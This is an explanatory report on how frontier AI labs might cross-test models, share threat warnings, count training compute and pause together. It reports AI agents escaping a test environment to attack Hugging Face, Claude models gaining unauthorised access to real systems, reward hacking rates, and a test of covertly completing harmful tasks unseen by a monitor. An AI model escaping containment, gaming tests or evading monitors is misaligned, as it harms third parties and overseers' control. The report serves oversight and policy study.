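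Under the reported terms, each lab would get API access to the other's commercial models and promise not to keep the other's data. The terms excluded unreleased models, according to 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, a Chinese financial news item. The contract would therefore have made the 2025 exercise a legal obligation without giving testers access to much more. Even if signed, it wouldn't have let Anthropic test the agents behind the July break-ins beforehand.

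### Why early access is hard to give

Suppose a lab plans to release a model in six weeks, and a rival's tests would show that it gives false reports about unfinished work. If the rival tests the model now instead of after it goes on sale, the lab can fix the problem or postpone the release before customers discover it. But the rival also learns what the model does well and when it is coming out, and can rush to release a competing product.

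Ehsan adds that cross-testing would show a competitor a model's guardrails and failures. It could also make distillation easier, where a strong model's answers are used to train a cheaper model to imitate it. The promise not to keep data was presumably meant to prevent this, but that promise is hard to check because the tester controls its own records of the answers.

Lawyers may worry more about liability. If a rival warns a lab in writing and the lab releases the model anyway, anyone the model harms can use the warning in court. Elon Musk, who supports cross-testing, said the liability "would be enormous". Ehsan concludes that a voluntary arrangement is unstable, since a lab that stays out avoids these written warnings. This probably overstates the difference between joining and staying out, because a lab's own tests leave records too. But a competitor's warning would be harder to explain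 away than an engineer's email, and a lab that expects lawsuits might well prefer not to receive one.

Labs could still get some of the benefit in at least three ways, which differ in who sees the model and who sees the tests.

In September 2026, Musk proposed that xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and three or four Chinese companies test each other's models before release. He said this would be better than correcting your own homework, but admitted that his rivals hadn't agreed, according to La Tercera's *Elon Musk propone que las grandes empresas de IA prueben los modelos*. Rivals have the skill to find problems and a motive to report them, but they also have a motive to exaggerate, since a false alarm could delay a competitor's product. The work would also grow quickly as more labs joined. If eight labs each tested the other seven, every round of releases would need 56 sets of tests.

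A neutral outside evaluator could cover the same eight labs with eight sets of tests, and no lab would have to show its model to a competitor. The startup Gray Swan already compares released models this way. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* describes Gray Swan's tests for reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the task. Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this 0.8% of the time, and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash did it 62.8% of the time. Those figures are easier to compare than any results from the 2025 exercise because one group ran the same tests on both models.

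Gray Swan says it pays for its public assessments itself and controls the conclusions, but it has also developed tests jointly with Nvidia, whose models it grades. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) found that conflicts of interest are a wider concern, and that evaluators have much less power than the companies they assess. Anthropic and OpenAI have both said they will work more with outside evaluators, some of them embedded in the labs. Even so, Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reported that much of the testing still took place inside the companies in November. A neutral evaluator also has to decide how much to share with other labs. Reporting only that a model passed protects the developer's secrets but teaches the other labs very little about how to test their own.

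**Exchanging tests.** A lab can give its tests to rivals to run on their own models. The rivals can then test unreleased models without revealing anything about them. The people who know a model best can also set it up properly, which would have avoided many of the tool errors of 2025. Bowman and colleagues expected closely coordinated exercises to remain a small part of Anthropic's safety testing, because these take so much organising, and thought that publishing tests might work better at scale. Anthropic has released several of its own tests, including SHADE-Arena, which measures whether a model can carry out a harmful task without a monitor noticing.

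The drawback is that the developer is again testing its own model, so it could leave out a bad result or train the model to pass the tests. A lab could make this harder by publishing half of its tests and giving the rest to an outside evaluator, who would run both halves on a rival's model before release. If the model did much better on the published half, the evaluator would have good reason to suspect that the developer had trained it to pass those tests.

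## What do labs tell each other about threats, weaknesses and incidents?

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum have agreed to warn each other about certain dangers, and the Forum says they do. Outsiders can check very little of this, because the Forum has published neither the agreement nor any warning sent under it. They know most about the exchange of information on Chinese companies copying American models. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the other labs seem to have learned about it from the news.

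### The agreement of March 2025

The agreement covers three kinds of information, according to Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*:

- Vulnerabilities: flaws that make a model less safe or secure. A jailbreak is one example, such as the past-tense questions that worked on the Claude models in 2025.
- Threats: attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or tamper with it. A lab under attack could pass on the internet addresses that the attackers used.
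- Capabilities of concern: abilities that could cause large-scale harm. A lab might report that its new model can help a novice plan a biological attack, or can carry out cyberattacks without human help.

Only the Frontier Model Forum's member firms may receive this information, so xAI, Mistral, the Chinese labs and governments get none of it. In February 2026 the Forum planned to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies, according to its *Progress Update*. Three months later it was still working on this.

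Members may use what they receive only for purposes related to safety and security. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine such purposes, including improving safeguards, doing safety research and testing a company's own systems. If Anthropic told Meta about a new jailbreak, Meta could train its own models to resist it, but presumably couldn't use the information to persuade customers that Claude is easy to trick.

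The Frontier Model Forum says members have shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. It has also used the exchange to write guidance and build test data for dual-use prompts, which are questions that a scientist and a terrorist might both ask. The May brief adds that the first year led to concrete improvements at member firms, but it gives no examples or figures, so readers can't tell how active the exchange is.

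Readers also can't find out whether members ever have to share anything, how soon they would have to do so, or what happens to a recipient that uses a warning to compete. The Forum calls the agreement voluntary and says it "enables" members to share, which suggests that it permits sharing but doesn't require it. If so, a lab could keep quiet about a serious flaw without breaking the agreement.

### Sharing, reporting and responding

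The Forum's May brief separates three activities that people often confuse. Suppose a model escapes a closed test environment. Shutting it down and cutting off its access is incident response. If the event meets a legal definition, the lab may then have to notify a public authority, which is incident reporting. Information sharing is telling other labs how the model escaped, so that they can check for the same weakness. It can happen continuously and in every direction, even without an incident.

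The Frontier Model Forum handles only information sharing. Its slides for a NIST workshop, which share the brief's title, state that it is not involved in mandatory incident reporting. The brief argues for keeping sharing and reporting separate because companies will share less if something they say in confidence can create a duty to report it. It also suggests that voluntary sharing is better suited to near misses and early warning signs, which may be too minor for a formal report.

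This is reasonable, but it also suits the Forum's members, who would decide which events were minor and be the only ones to hear about them.

### Copying by Chinese competitors

In April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported that the three companies were using the Forum to share information about adversarial distillation. Labs distil their own models to make cheaper versions. Distillation is adversarial when a competitor trains a model on the answers of another lab's model, in breach of that lab's terms of service.

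A hypothetical case shows why sharing information would help. A company wants three million answers, so it opens 100 accounts at each of three labs and asks 10,000 questions from each account. No single account stands out. But if the labs compare records and find the same payment details behind accounts at all three, they can work out that one customer is making unusually heavy use of their models.

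Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reports that OpenAI confirmed it was taking part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment. One unnamed source said US officials estimate that unauthorised distillation costs billions of dollars a year in lost profit. The labs also object on security grounds, saying that a copied model may lack the original's safeguards.

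Politicians seem to find the commercial reason more persuasive. In July, after the Chinese lab Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model, senior US officials described distillation as "stealing". Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls* argued that national security was the better reason to act and pointed out that nobody knows how much of Kimi's ability came from distillation.

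Labs may share most readily when the same outsider is costing all of them money, and this case fits that pattern well. Every American lab loses customers to a cheap copy, and telling a rival about a suspicious account reveals little that the rival could use against the lab that reports it.

But outsiders probably hear more about distillation than about other warnings. Unnamed insiders described the distillation warnings to a reporter, and OpenAI was already complaining to Congress about DeepSeek. Nobody has a similar reason to publicise a collection of jailbreaks. The Forum says its members share those too, even though they have no common competitor to blame for them. Even on distillation, members held back some information because they weren't sure what antitrust law allowed.

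So the case supports the weaker claim that a common commercial interest makes sharing easier. It may matter just as much that reporting distillation makes a lab look like a victim. Reporting its own failure makes a lab look careless, and the record of labs doing so is much less encouraging.

### Who knew about the Hugging Face intrusion

The OpenAI agents were taking a cybersecurity test when they got out of their closed environment. Several sources together show who found out what, and how:

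- Late May: a team inside OpenAI saw models reaching the open internet from their test environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. An internal alert in June didn't stop the test.
- 8 to 13 July: the agents carried out the attack, which peaked from 11 July, as Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reported. Hugging Face detected the intruder itself and ended the attack two days later, according to Tom's Hardware. OpenAI didn't know its agents were responsible.
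- 16 July: Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, and said it had told law enforcement. It didn't know whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.
- 17 July: OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data.
- 19 and 20 July: an OpenAI monitoring tool raised an alert, and a day later the company found evidence that its own agents were the attackers. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI realised this when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and learned that they had already been cancelled.
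- 21 July: OpenAI (2026) publicly accepted responsibility. A week later it said it had told the maker of the software whose flaw the agents had exploited, and was notifying the owners of other services they had used.
- 26 August: OpenAI published its technical report, and METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, published their own analysis.

According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, OpenAI also notified European authorities, and California officials said the incident didn't meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. The documented channels are therefore public statements, direct contact with affected companies, and notices to authorities. None of these accounts mentions a private warning to another lab, through the Frontier Model Forum or otherwise. The Forum's list of publications had nothing about the incident in early September.

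OpenAI may have sent a confidential warning, since one would leave no public trace. But it only learned of the break-in on 20 July and announced it publicly the next day, so a private warning in between would have made little difference.

The weeks from late May to early July matter more. By then OpenAI had evidence that models could get out of a test environment. This seems to fit the agreement's third category, since the Forum gives model autonomy and offensive hacking as examples. The Forum's brief, published that same month, had also recommended voluntarily sharing this kind of early sign.

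The warning would have been useful to other labs. Because of the incident, Anthropic reviewed its own tests and found three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems from badly configured test environments, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic Investigate Tens Of Thousands Of AI Incidents*. A message from OpenAI in early June might have prompted that review weeks sooner. But OpenAI hadn't acted on the signs itself, and a lab is unlikely to warn others about something it doesn't yet consider serious.

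OpenAI's public announcement did much of what a private channel is supposed to do. Matias and Zhang (2026) report in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that developers quickly found similar incidents at other firms after the announcement, which nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. The announcement also reached companies outside the Forum. Hugging Face, the company that the agents attacked, isn't a member, so even a prompt warning through the Forum wouldn't have reached it.

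Disclosure can carry legal risk, though. Linford (2026) reported in *California takes OpenAI's AI agent testing to court* that California sued OpenAI in November over 80 loss-of-control incidents, including this one. A lab's lawyers might conclude that it should tell other labs and the public less next time.

The number of incidents also makes sharing difficult. By late September OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. Most are not known to have caused any harm, and many have never become public, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Probe Tens Of Thousands Of AI Model Security Incidents*. No lab could usefully read thousands of reports from each of its rivals, so to share incidents routinely, labs would need a common rule for which ones to pass on. OpenAI introduced its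 own rules for tracking and disclosing such incidents in September, which an analyst quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior* called internal and voluntary.

### When knowing more makes a race more dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, gives a reason to doubt that more sharing would be better. The paper presents a mathematical model of teams competing to build the first powerful AI.

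Each team in the model has a randomly assigned capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works safely. If it doesn't, there is a disaster that is equally bad for everyone.

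A team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe success at 1 minus a number called enmity. If enmity is 0, the team values a rival's safe success as much as its own, and if enmity is 1, it considers that success as bad as a disaster.

In one example, two teams have an enmity of 0.5, meaning each values the other's safe success half as much as its own. Each team's capability is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. Team A's is 0.9, Team B's is 0.7, and both teams know both values.

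Suppose A chooses a safety level of 0.8, for a score of 0.1. B can win by choosing a level just below 0.6, which gives it almost a 60% chance of safe success, worth about 0.6. Letting A win is worth only 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 to B, so B cuts its precautions and wins. A must therefore choose a lower level. If A chooses 0.4, its score is 0.5, and B would have to go below 0.2 to beat it. Winning would then be worth slightly less than 0.2 to B, while letting A win is worth 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. This is the highest level at which B doesn't gain by undercutting A, so A chooses it and wins, with a 60% chance of disaster.

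The highest safety level the leader can sustain is its lead divided by the enmity, capped at 1. Here that is 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4.

Now suppose neither team knows its own capability or its rival's. If both take every precaution, each has an even chance of winning. A team that cut its safety level to 0.9 would raise its chance of winning to only about 60%, and the added risk of disaster would slightly outweigh the gain. So both teams take every precaution, and A still wins, but with no risk of disaster.

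Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman concluded that the danger grows as teams learn more about each other's capabilities and their own. But real labs already know roughly how good their own models are. For them the useful comparison is between knowing only their own capability and knowing everyone's, and here the model's equations give a mixed answer:

| What the teams know (enmity 0.5, A's capability 0.9) | A's safety level | Chance of disaster |
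|---|---|---|
| Neither capability | 1 | 0% |
| Only their own | 0.6 | 40% |
| Both, and B has 0.7 | 0.4 | 60% |
| Both, and B has 0.3 | 1 | 0% |

When A knows only its own capability, it has to allow for the possibility that B is close behind. Learning that B is close makes A less careful, while learning that B is far behind lets A take every precaution. Averaged over all possible pairs of teams, the chance of disaster at this level of enmity is 56% when each team knows only its own capability and 42% when both teams know both capabilities. If capability counts for more in the race and enmity is high, disaster can instead be more likely when both teams know both capabilities. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, by Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager, presents a later model in which the effect of disclosure also depends on the kind of race.

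The model simplifies a lot by assuming one race, one prize and one moment of decision. Real labs release AI systems every few months and can see how their rivals' released systems perform, so a private exchange would mainly add information about unreleased ones. That may still cause trouble if a lab learns from it that a small cut in testing would put it ahead.

### Which warnings carry this risk

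The argument applies to information about who is ahead, such as how well an unreleased model performs, when it will be ready and how large a training run a lab has started. Within the Forum's agreement, it applies mostly to information about capabilities of concern. If a lab reports that its new model can carry out long cyberattacks on its own, it warns its rivals about a danger but also tells them how good the model is.

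Jailbreaks and attackers' addresses are different, because a rival learns almost nothing from them about its place in the race. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom favoured partial openness that lets outsiders contribute to a project's safety work.

Even this kind of sharing might not reduce the danger as much as it seems to. Trager and other researchers have pointed out that when safety becomes easier to achieve, developers may respond by developing AI faster. A lab that receives a good defence against jailbreaks might release a more dangerous model sooner because it trusts the defence. That would cancel some of the benefit, though probably not all of it, and it is a poor reason to leave a known weakness unfixed in five other companies' models.

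A report of a containment failure helps every lab that runs similar tests by explaining how the model got out, but the escape is also some evidence of the model's skill. In early June, OpenAI could have described the weakness in its test environment without naming the model or giving its scores or any release date. The Forum could also have removed OpenAI's name before passing the warning on, although with only six members, the others might have guessed it.

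## How would labs count and report their computing power?

An agreement that applies only to the most powerful models needs a way to identify them, and training compute is one of the few measures a lab can estimate before the model exists. Labs have reason to keep this figure secret, because it is a good clue to how close they are to their rivals. They would also have to agree on what to count. Otherwise, two honest labs could train the same model in the same way and report totals that differ by almost half, because one counted work that the other left out.

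### Two ways to count

One method starts from the model. A lab feeds it text in tokens, which are short pieces such as a word or part of a word. Processing a token takes about two operations for each parameter (another name for a weight), a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. So:

Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

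The other method starts from the hardware:

Training compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that the chips achieve in practice, since they spend some of the time waiting for data.

Suppose a lab trains a model with 100 billion active parameters on 14 trillion tokens. The first formula gives 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.4 × 10¹³ = 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the lab has 10,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and runs them at 40% utilisation, they do 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. The run then takes 2.1 million seconds, or about 24 days.

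The word "active" matters because many large models use only some of their parameters for each token. If this model had 400 billion parameters in total and the lab used that number in the formula, it would report four times the correct amount. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how to count compute under the EU's AI Act, apply the formula with total parameters only to dense models, which use every parameter for every token.

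Even careful estimates by the two methods rarely match. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, found that they differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average across 23 pairs. It suggests that labs report both figures and use the geometric mean, the square root of their product. If the hardware method gave 1.4 times as much for the run above, the two figures would be 8.4 × 10²⁴ and 1.18 × 10²⁵, with a geometric mean of 9.9 × 10²⁴.

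These differences have legal consequences near 10²⁵ FLOP. Above that level, EU law presumes that a model may pose systemic risks, and its developer has extra duties such as testing it and reporting serious incidents. In this case the two methods put the model on opposite sides of this threshold, and their mean is just below it.

### What else went into the model

The 24 days cover only pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Suppose the lab then spends 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP on reinforcement learning, where the model attempts problems and the lab adjusts it to make successful attempts more likely.

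Suppose also that some of the training text was synthetic. An earlier model of the same size wrote 10 trillion tokens, and the lab kept the best of them. Writing a token takes only the first two operations per parameter, so generating all 10 trillion took 2 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

| Work | FLOP | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 8.4 × 10²⁴ | 8.4 × 10²⁴ |
| Reinforcement learning | 2 × 10²⁴ | 1.04 × 10²⁵ |
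| Writing synthetic data | 2 × 10²⁴ | 1.24 × 10²⁵ |

Either extra item alone takes the lab over 10²⁵, so the lab stays under the threshold only if the rules let it leave out all or most of both.

### Three sets of rules

The Commission bases its enforcement on its guidelines, though they aren't binding. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute gives the industry's own recommendations. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) offer a stricter alternative and argue that the Forum's rules would let developers hide a large part of their work.

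Casper and his co-authors propose seven principles. A developer should count all the compute and money it used to develop the model, except open resources that others provided for free and work done only to reduce risks to society. It may use reasonable estimates, but must produce an itemised report that an auditor can check. Regulators should set separate thresholds for compute and cost, and regularly update the thresholds and the counting rules.

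| Work | Frontier Model Forum | European Commission | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing private synthetic data | No rule | Counts, including discarded text | Counts |
| Training a teacher model for distillation | No rule | Doesn't count | Counts |
| Abandoned runs | Don't count | Don't count if they only taught people lessons | Count |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | Doesn't count | Doesn't count | Counts |
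| Safety testing | No rule | Doesn't count | Doesn't count if it only reduces risk |
| Permitted error | Approximations that change the total by less than 5% | 30% | Reasonable estimates, with no fixed limit |

Under the Commission's rules, the lab in the example would report 1.24 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Casper and his co-authors would count the same amount or more, depending on what else the lab had tried. The figure under the Forum's brief is more open to dispute, because the brief doesn't mention synthetic data and has no specific rule for reinforcement learning.

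Adjusting a model during reinforcement learning is clearly training. Generating its attempts at the problems is less clearly training, since a model also generates answers when customers use it. If the lab trained on every attempt, generating them would have used about a quarter of the 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Excluding that quarter and the synthetic data gives a total of 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, again just under the threshold.

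When a model learns from its own attempts at a task, generating those attempts can take nearly all of the computation. Erben and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Choosing each move took about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP, while training on that move took only about 10¹¹. A rule that counted only the training step would miss more than 99% of the computation. Erben and colleagues would also count the play, because it produced training data tailored to that particular model.

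### Which choices invite gaming

A counting rule is easy to game if a lab can move work into an exempt category and still benefit from it. Distillation probably gives labs the most room to do this. Suppose a lab trains a large model with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, uses its answers to train a small model with another 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and sells only the small one. The Commission counts the computation that produced the large model's answers but not the computation that trained the large model, so the small model could stay below the threshold.

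The lab would have to report the teacher separately if it put that model on the European market. Using a model internally can count as putting it on the market, but only if the use is essential to a product or service or affects people's rights. A lab could dispute whether teaching another model qualifies.

Casper and colleagues argue that leaving out the cost of a "teacher" model, which another model learns from, has already misled people. The Chinese lab DeepSeek reported direct development costs of less than $6 million for its V3 model, but this left out the cost of training R1, another DeepSeek model that V3 had learned from. A fair argument for leaving the teacher out, though, is that if one teacher trained ten small models and each model's total had to include the teacher's full cost, all ten would look like frontier models.

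Abandoned runs raise a similar problem. Suppose the lab trains four versions of its model, each with 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP of pre-training, and keeps the best. Under the Forum's rule the pre-training total is 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, while counting all four gives 3.36 × 10²⁵. For synthetic data, the Commission sensibly counts discarded samples. If a lab generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, all 100 count, because the lab needed them to find the ten. The same reasoning seems to apply to choosing the best of four models, but the Commission's examples don't include that case.

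Counting every failure would also cause problems. It would penalise experiments, and there is no clear line between general research and work on a particular model. Casper and colleagues accept that some grey areas will remain, which is one reason they want itemised reports.

Recomputation seems the safest thing to exclude from the count. A lab can store intermediate results until it needs them again, or save memory by recalculating them. Recalculating all of them raises the count from six operations per parameter per token to eight, which would bring the pre-training run to 1.12 × 10²⁵ FLOP without making the finished model more capable. The drawback of excluding recomputation is that the chips do perform the extra operations, so a hardware estimate will include them unless the lab subtracts them.

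Some of the other exemptions are also open to abuse:

- Public data: the Commission exempts synthetic data that anyone can access. The lab in the example could publish its 10 trillion tokens and stop counting them, although its rivals could then use them too. Casper and colleagues suggest still counting anything that the same developer released shortly before it began work on the model, for example within six months.
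- Safety work: under Casper's principles, a lab could describe a round of training as safety work when it also made the model better at programming. The authors would require a written justification that an auditor can check.
- Margins: a lab whose true total was 1.24 × 10²⁵ could report 9.6 × 10²⁴ and be within the Commission's 30% margin. The figure has to be the lab's best judgement, so deliberately reporting a low one would break the rule, but that would be hard to prove.

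If the original developer continues training a model after release, the Commission treats the result as the same model and adds the new computation to the total. Another company that modifies the model normally becomes responsible for the result only if the modification uses more than a third as much compute as the original training. For the model in the example, that threshold is about 4.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

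The one-third limit is high. According to Erben and colleagues, DeepSeek spent only about 20% of R1's compute on the later training that improved its reasoning. A company that did the same to another developer's model would stay under the limit. The Commission admits that few modifications currently reach it and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking.

The Forum treats later versions differently. If a lab makes several variants of one underlying model and more than one exceeds a threshold, it has to report only the best one in a fixed period, such as six months. This saves a lot of paperwork, but the developer can use its own evaluation to decide which variant is best, and the most capable variant isn't necessarily the most dangerous.

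### What labs would tell each other

Labs that sell models in Europe must already notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model's training compute has passed or will pass 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main training run starts, report it to two significant figures and explain their method. Labs send the notice through a confidential channel. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine companies that break the rules, according to its *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

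An agreement between labs could extend this to models that never reach the European market. It could also set common units and settle whether to count total or active parameters and how to treat recomputation. The Forum and the Commission already agree that every operation should count equally, regardless of its numerical precision. Labs would still have to use the chip's peak speed for the precision they chose, since chips usually work faster at lower precision.

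Signatories could also agree to give notice earlier. Erben and colleagues recommend a first notice when a lab decides how much compute to give a model, typically three to four weeks before training begins. They recommend a second when training ends and a third when the model is finished. For the 24-day run in the example, the first notice would arrive roughly seven weeks before pre-training ended.

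The first notice would list the number and type of chips, their expected utilisation, the length of the training run and the model's basic design. From this, the recipient could also infer something about the lab's chip holdings. The recipient would learn little about how dangerous the model might be, because nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. The notice would mainly give evaluators time to prepare.

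Deciding who should be notified is harder. If labs notified each other directly, each would learn how close its competitors were and might be tempted to cut its precautions. A neutral recipient, such as an audit firm or a standards body, could keep the exact figures private and tell the other signatories only that a lab was about to start a run above an agreed size. If there were very few signatories, they might guess which lab it was, but they wouldn't know how many chips it was using or when the run would finish.

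No publicly known arrangement commits labs to report their computing power. The Forum's brief recommends a way of counting it but doesn't commit any member to report a figure. The Forum's information-sharing agreement and the White House Accord deal with other matters, according to their public announcements. Labs may still have a private arrangement to exchange compute figures.

### Checking a reported figure

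A lab can understate its computing by misdescribing a training run or by leaving one out. The simplest way to check for a misdescribed run is to compare the two counting methods. If a lab says it used 10,000 chips for 24 days, an outsider can already use arithmetic to work out whether that fits the reported model size and amount of training text. But the lab supplies all the numbers, so a careful liar could make them match.

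Records held by other companies are harder for a lab to fake. A cloud company that rents chips to a lab has data on how the lab uses them, and could use it to estimate the size of a training run. Erben and colleagues expect some cloud companies to resist sharing this data because of client confidentiality, and they found it unclear whether the AI Act gives anyone the power to demand it.

A voluntary agreement might have an advantage here, since the signatories could authorise their cloud suppliers to release the records. This permission would help less with a lab that owns its data centres. Google and Microsoft also rent out computing power and develop their own models, so the company confirming a lab's figure could be a competitor.

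Electricity metering is already routine, and the records cover both rented and owned machines. If each of the 10,000 chips drew 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, the run would use about 8 gigawatt-hours. A meter can show that a data centre was busy, but not whether the chips were training a model or running one for customers. Electricity records can therefore set a rough upper limit on how much training took place.

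Chip telemetry, the automatic record of what each chip is doing, could separate training from other work more reliably. Operators collect some of this data for their own purposes, but they could edit it before an inspector saw it. An outsider could trust the record only if the chips signed their own logs in a way the owner couldn't alter. That would probably require new, independently tested security features, so telemetry is the least mature of these methods.

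Sampled audits need less new technology. Suppose an auditor has a full list of the lab's 10,000 chips, which provide about 5.8 million chip-hours over 24 days. If the lab used a tenth of those hours for a hidden run and the auditor picked 20 at random, the chance of picking at least one hidden hour would be 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%.

The auditor would still have to recognise a false explanation. The auditor could have the lab repeat a short stretch of training and compare the results, but large training runs don't repeat exactly, so the auditor would have to decide how much difference to accept. The lab could also do the hidden work on unlisted chips. Financial auditors routinely use sampling, but sampling training runs still needs common standards and practice.

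Some evidence can at least help an auditor decide where to look. Erben and colleagues suggest investigating models that perform unusually well for their reported compute, although a lab may simply have found a better training method. They also recommend protected channels for whistleblowers, who may offer the best chance of finding a run that a lab never declared. Erben and colleagues think comprehensive verification probably can't be achieved without new laws or international agreements, even with all these methods.

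### Is training compute still a good guide?

Training compute predicted a model's ability better when nearly all of it went into pre-training. Now a lab can let a finished model spend ten times as long on each problem, which may improve its answers without adding to its training compute. Reinforcement learning can also produce large gains with modest compute. Erben and colleagues cite an experiment in which specialised training raised a small model's score on a set of mathematics problems from 45% to 68%, using about 2% more compute.

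Training methods also keep improving, so each year a lab needs less computing power to reach the same level of ability. A model just under a fixed computing threshold today may be more capable than one that was well over it a few years ago.

Erben and colleagues accept all this and still recommend compute as a first filter. They would use it to pick out the ten to twenty most advanced models for closer examination, not to measure how dangerous each one is. A lab can estimate compute before training a model, but can test capabilities only once there is a model to test. Models that use more compute also tend to cost more, so the burden falls mostly on companies that can afford it. A lot of pre-training still seems necessary before the newer techniques can produce a frontier model. The Forum takes a similar view and would prefer to move to thresholds based on capability once better measures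 exist.

This is a reasonable defence, but a filter for the leading models works only if somebody keeps adjusting it. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that an internal Commission note in February 2026 listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities. Two months later, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass 10²⁵ FLOP within months and that the Commission still hadn't committed to an update. Erben and colleagues had recommended raising the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP and reviewing it twice a year. The model in the example would then be far below the threshold under any of the three sets of rules, and labs would argue about larger models instead.

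A compute threshold also needs to be backed by another way to catch models that fall below it. The Commission can designate a model as a systemic risk regardless of its training compute. Casper and colleagues would add a cost threshold, so that a lab couldn't stay below the compute threshold by replacing machine-written data with expensive human writing. Labs could adopt a version of the Commission's approach by letting any signatory request outside tests of a model that performs far better than expected for its reported compute. A small model that had learned from a large, unreported one would then face the same tests as larger models.

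## Could labs agree to slow down or pause together?

By December 2026 the leading labs had talked a good deal about slowing down together but, as far as outsiders know, had never done it. OpenAI and Anthropic each held back some of their own work that year. A lab that pauses alone can decide what to stop and when to start again, but labs that pause together have to agree on both, as well as on what starts the pause and who checks that everyone has stopped.

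### A pause that starts with a failed test

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, asked every lab to stop its training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its open letter, but no lab paused. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, says this was because no lab trusted the others to do the same.

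Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a more specific scheme, in which a failed safety test starts the pause. As Felstead describes it, it works like this:

1. Test: labs test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. Pause: if a model fails, its developer stops further work on it.
3. Notice: the other labs learn about the failure.
4. Matching pauses: the other labs stop developing similar models.
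5. Investigation: researchers study the dangerous capability and find ways to reduce the risk.
6. Resumption: labs go back to work once they meet defined safety thresholds.

Matching pauses, in which other labs stop for as long as the lab that failed a test, make it easier for a lab to admit a failure. Suppose Lab A is three months ahead of Lab B, and a failed test delays it by two months. A's lead shrinks to one month if B carries on, but stays at three if B also stops for two months. Without matching pauses, the lab that searches most thoroughly for dangers is likely to lose the most time.

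Alaga and Schuett describe several versions, which differ in how firmly the labs commit themselves:

- Public pressure: each lab decides for itself whether to pause, and risks only its reputation if it doesn't. For this to work at all, outsiders have to find out about the failed test.
- A formal agreement: the labs promise each other to pause. They need common definitions, a duty to notify, a way to check and some penalty for a lab that carries on.
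- A common auditor: each lab signs its own contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and starts the pauses. Every lab then has to trust that auditor with its unreleased models.

The first version is easy for a lab to accept, but for that reason it may achieve little. Felstead warns that the firmer versions carry more risk under competition law.

### One failed test, four labs

Suppose four labs have signed a formal agreement. A model fails their test if it can break into at least five of ten practice networks without human help. Halfway through training, Lab A's new model breaks into seven. Lab A stops training it and notifies the others.

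They now have to work out whether their own models are similar. Lab B's model has used about as much training compute as Lab A's. Lab C's has used only a third as much, but Lab C has trained it heavily on programming. Lab D hasn't run the test yet. If "similar" means similar compute, Lab C can carry on, even though its model may be the best of the four at hacking. If it means a similar test score, Lab D has a good reason to put off its test. The labs could avoid both problems by agreeing to run the same test on every model above a fairly low compute limit within a week of the notice, and to stop if the model fails or they miss the deadline.

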